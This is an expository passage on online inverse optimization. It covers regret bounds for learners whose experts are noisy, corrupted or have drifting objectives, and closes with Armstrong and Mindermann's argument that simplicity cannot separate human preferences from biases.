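Each term of the sum is the error in the estimate times the error in the recorded features. The learner fixes θ_t before the record arrives, so feature errors with mean zero tend to cancel over time. The errors from habitually taking 1 instead of 2 do not cancel, and they add about 1 to the sum every day once the estimate is near 1.

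### Experts who are nearly optimal

For linear objectives, Sakaue and colleagues prove a bound that gets worse only slowly as the expert's mistakes add up. The expert may choose any feasible option. θ_true lies in a known convex set, and the option sets are bounded. The learner does not need to know Δ_T. Its shortfall compared with the expert's actual choices is at most of order

d log T + √(Δ_T d log T).

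In general, no learner can guarantee a low loss measured against the best options. If the expert always chose the zero vector, the choices would contain no information about θ_true, and this loss could grow in proportion to T.

The method is MetaGrad, which runs about log T copies of the online Newton step with different step sizes and averages their estimates. The proof again uses q_t, the suboptimality loss plus the shortfall in round t. With an imperfect expert q_t can be negative, but only by as much as δ_t, the utility that the expert lost in that round. It follows that

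q_t² ≤ B(q_t + 2δ_t),

where B is an upper bound on the size of q_t. MetaGrad keeps Σ_t q_t below the order of √(d log T · Σ_t q_t²) + B d log T. Replacing the squares by the bound above leaves Σ_t q_t on both sides, but only under a square root on the right, and solving for it gives the result.

A single online Newton step would have Δ_T itself in the bound, not under a square root. The difference is large when an expert constantly makes small mistakes. If the expert loses 0.01 per round for a million rounds and there are 50 weights, the bound, leaving out constants, is about 3,300 with the square root and 10,700 without it. As the number of rounds grows, the average bound per round goes to zero only with the square root.

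In a batch setting with independent observations, the same method gives an average estimate whose excess suboptimality loss is of order d log T/T, instead of 1/√T, if the expert is optimal.

### Experts who only have to beat the learner

Cai and colleagues show that their bound of 12√3 d holds even when the expert is not optimal. The attending physician's treatment only has to be at least as good as the resident's proposal, by the attending's own criterion. The bound is unchanged, but it now limits the shortfall relative to the attending's treatment. The condition is easy to meet while the resident is a beginner, but it gets harder as the resident improves, because an attending who makes small mistakes will sometimes choose a worse treatment than the resident proposed.

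Such rounds count as corrupted. In the geometric game from the previous section, the distance r_t = v_tᵀ(θ_true − θ_t) should never be negative. Let C be the total amount by which it falls below zero over all rounds. With smaller steps, the sum of the positive distances is at most 8√3 d + 6C, so the shortfall is at most about 28d + 12C. No learner can do better than order √d + C, so a dependence on C is unavoidable.

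To choose the step size, the learner needs an upper bound on C. If the corruption is mild, halving the original steps is enough. Cai and colleagues prove that this tolerates up to 4d/3 rounds of arbitrary data, or 66 with 50 weights. Under heavier corruption, the rapidly shrinking steps that made the bound independent of T become a problem, because they limit the total distance the estimate can move. Enough corrupted rounds can push the estimate so far off that it never recovers, and the learner then loses a fixed amount per round even if the expert is honest from then on. Cai and colleagues leave open whether a learner can achieve order d + C without knowing C.

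### Detecting mistakes by contradiction

Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, do not need that knowledge, but only when the set of options is M-convex, as when a customer chooses a fixed number of items from a list. A choice from an M-convex set is optimal exactly when no single feasible swap improves it. So if no two items are worth the same to the customer, and she takes item i when she could have swapped it for item j, then i is worth more to her. The learner records this as an arrow from i to j.

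Its estimate is the center of mass of all weight vectors, with entries between 0 and 1, that agree with the arrows. Every wrong prediction leads to a new arrow that removes at least 1/e of this region's volume. As long as the arrows are consistent, the region contains all the vectors that share some complete ranking of the d items, and these make up 1/d! of the original cube. The number of mistakes is therefore at most ln(d!)/0.459, which is of order d log d, or about 324 for 50 items.

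Suppose a customer who likes apples best, then bananas, then cherries, once takes cherries when bananas were available. The wrong arrow from cherries to bananas has no effect while she chooses between apples and bananas. When she later takes bananas over cherries, the new arrow closes a cycle. A cycle means that at least one recorded choice was not optimal, so the learner deletes all its arrows and starts again. Each restart requires at least one new mistake, so C mistakes cause at most C restarts, and the bound is of order (C + 1)d log d. This argument assumes that no two items have equal value, because a tie could also produce a cycle.

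These results use different measures of corruption, and which is better depends on how the expert errs. Oki and Sakaue count suboptimal choices regardless of size, so their bound is useless for an expert who is slightly off in every round. Sakaue and colleagues add up the sizes of the mistakes, which suits that expert much better. For an expert who makes ten gross errors in a very long run, Oki and Sakaue's bound is better because it does not grow with T.

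### Objectives that change

The proof that gradient descent can follow a moving target also gives explicit constants. Suppose the estimates, the options and θ_true all lie in a ball of radius 1, and the learner starts at zero. When θ_true moves by a distance δ, its squared distance from the estimate rises by at most 4δ. If θ_true moves a total distance P, the cumulative shortfall is therefore at most

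2√((1 + 4P)T),

with a step size chosen for P and T. If someone's tastes reverse completely ten times in a million rounds, P is 20 and the bound is 18,000, or 0.018 per round.

The faster methods for linear objectives compare the learner with one fixed θ_true, so their proofs do not cover this case. Restarting them may help, but the losses can still be large. With 50 weights, Gupta and colleagues' learner loses at most about 90 between restarts if nothing changes. If it restarts every 2,000 rounds, it can lose up to 45,000 over the 500 blocks, and it could lose another 4,000 in each of the ten blocks with a reversal. The total of 85,000 is much more than the bound for gradient descent.

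Oki and Sakaue's learner restarts only when it finds a contradiction, which works better for sudden changes. Their proof extends to this case. If every choice is optimal for the customer's current tastes, a cycle can appear only when some of its arrows come from before a change and others from after it, so ten changes cause at most ten restarts. With 50 items, the learner then makes at most about 3,600 mistakes, however long the run. Gradual drift is harder for it because every small change in the ranking can trigger a restart.

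### What people want and how well they pursue it

The quantities Δ_T and C depend on θ_true, so one cannot compute them from the data alone. Identifying a choice as a mistake requires some prior knowledge of what the decision maker wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the version of the inverse problem in which each action affects the situation the person faces next. The learner tries to infer a reward function R from a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani, cited by Cai and colleagues, apply inverse optimization to offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy from stored data.

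Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's policy is the product of what they want and how they pursue it: π = p(R), where the planner p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases.
2. The most that behaviour can reveal is π itself.
3. For every R, some planner produces π, for example one that ignores R and always outputs π. So π alone rules out no reward function.
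4. Preferring the simplest pair (p, R), meaning the one with the shortest computer program, does not solve this. Any pair that produces π is about as complex as π or more so, and some absurd pairs add almost nothing. One combines the planner that ignores R with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
5. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of any reward it receives leaves π unchanged, at almost no cost in complexity.
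6. A pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to specify each bias in detail. One such detail is how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine.

The third step is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The fourth and fifth depend on a sensible choice of programming language, because in a contrived language the reasonable pair could have the shortest program. The sixth is a conjecture. Even without it, the fifth is damaging, because it means we cannot use simplicity to tell someone who wants R from someone who wants the opposite and fails systematically.

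More data would not help here, because the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Someone who takes 1 whenever the cap is 3 may have θ = 1 and choose perfectly, or may have θ = 2 and habitually take half of what would be best for them. The earlier ambiguities, such as whether a person who takes 1 wants only 1 or has a cap of 1, do disappear once the signals vary enough.

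All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them doesn't matter for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares them to two physical theories that agree on every observation, either of which would do for prediction. The choice matters when software acts on the inferred preferences and tries to improve on what the person does. For any policy the software adopts, its regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half that gap.

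Inverse optimization avoids the problem by assuming a planner that optimizes exactly or nearly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this assumption normative because observation alone cannot establish it. In the bound of Sakaue and colleagues, the assumption enters through Δ_T. The theorem holds for every θ in the candidate set, including −θ_true if the set contains it. But a good expert's choices are very poor when measured by −θ_true, so Δ_T is very large and the bound is vacuous. The guarantee is therefore informative about θ_true only if we assume that the expert is good at getting what they want.

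Many methods in inverse reinforcement learning assume noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. This allows for random slips, but a person who repeats the same mistake will still mislead the learner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman instead model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the preferences. A more ambitious approach treats biases as the best use of limited mental resources in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

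Data from a setting where the objective is known can also help. Suppose the person who takes 1 at home joins an experiment that pays them according to a known formula. The best amount under that formula is 3, and they take 1.5, which suggests a habit of taking half the best amount. If they have the same habit at home, then θ = 2. This inference still assumes that the person wants the money and plans the same way in both settings, but that is easier to defend than assuming perfect choices.

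People's judgments of one another are another source of information. Observers often agree about when somebody is acting against their own interests, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They suggest building such assumptions into the learner. However, these judgments differ between cultures, and people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.
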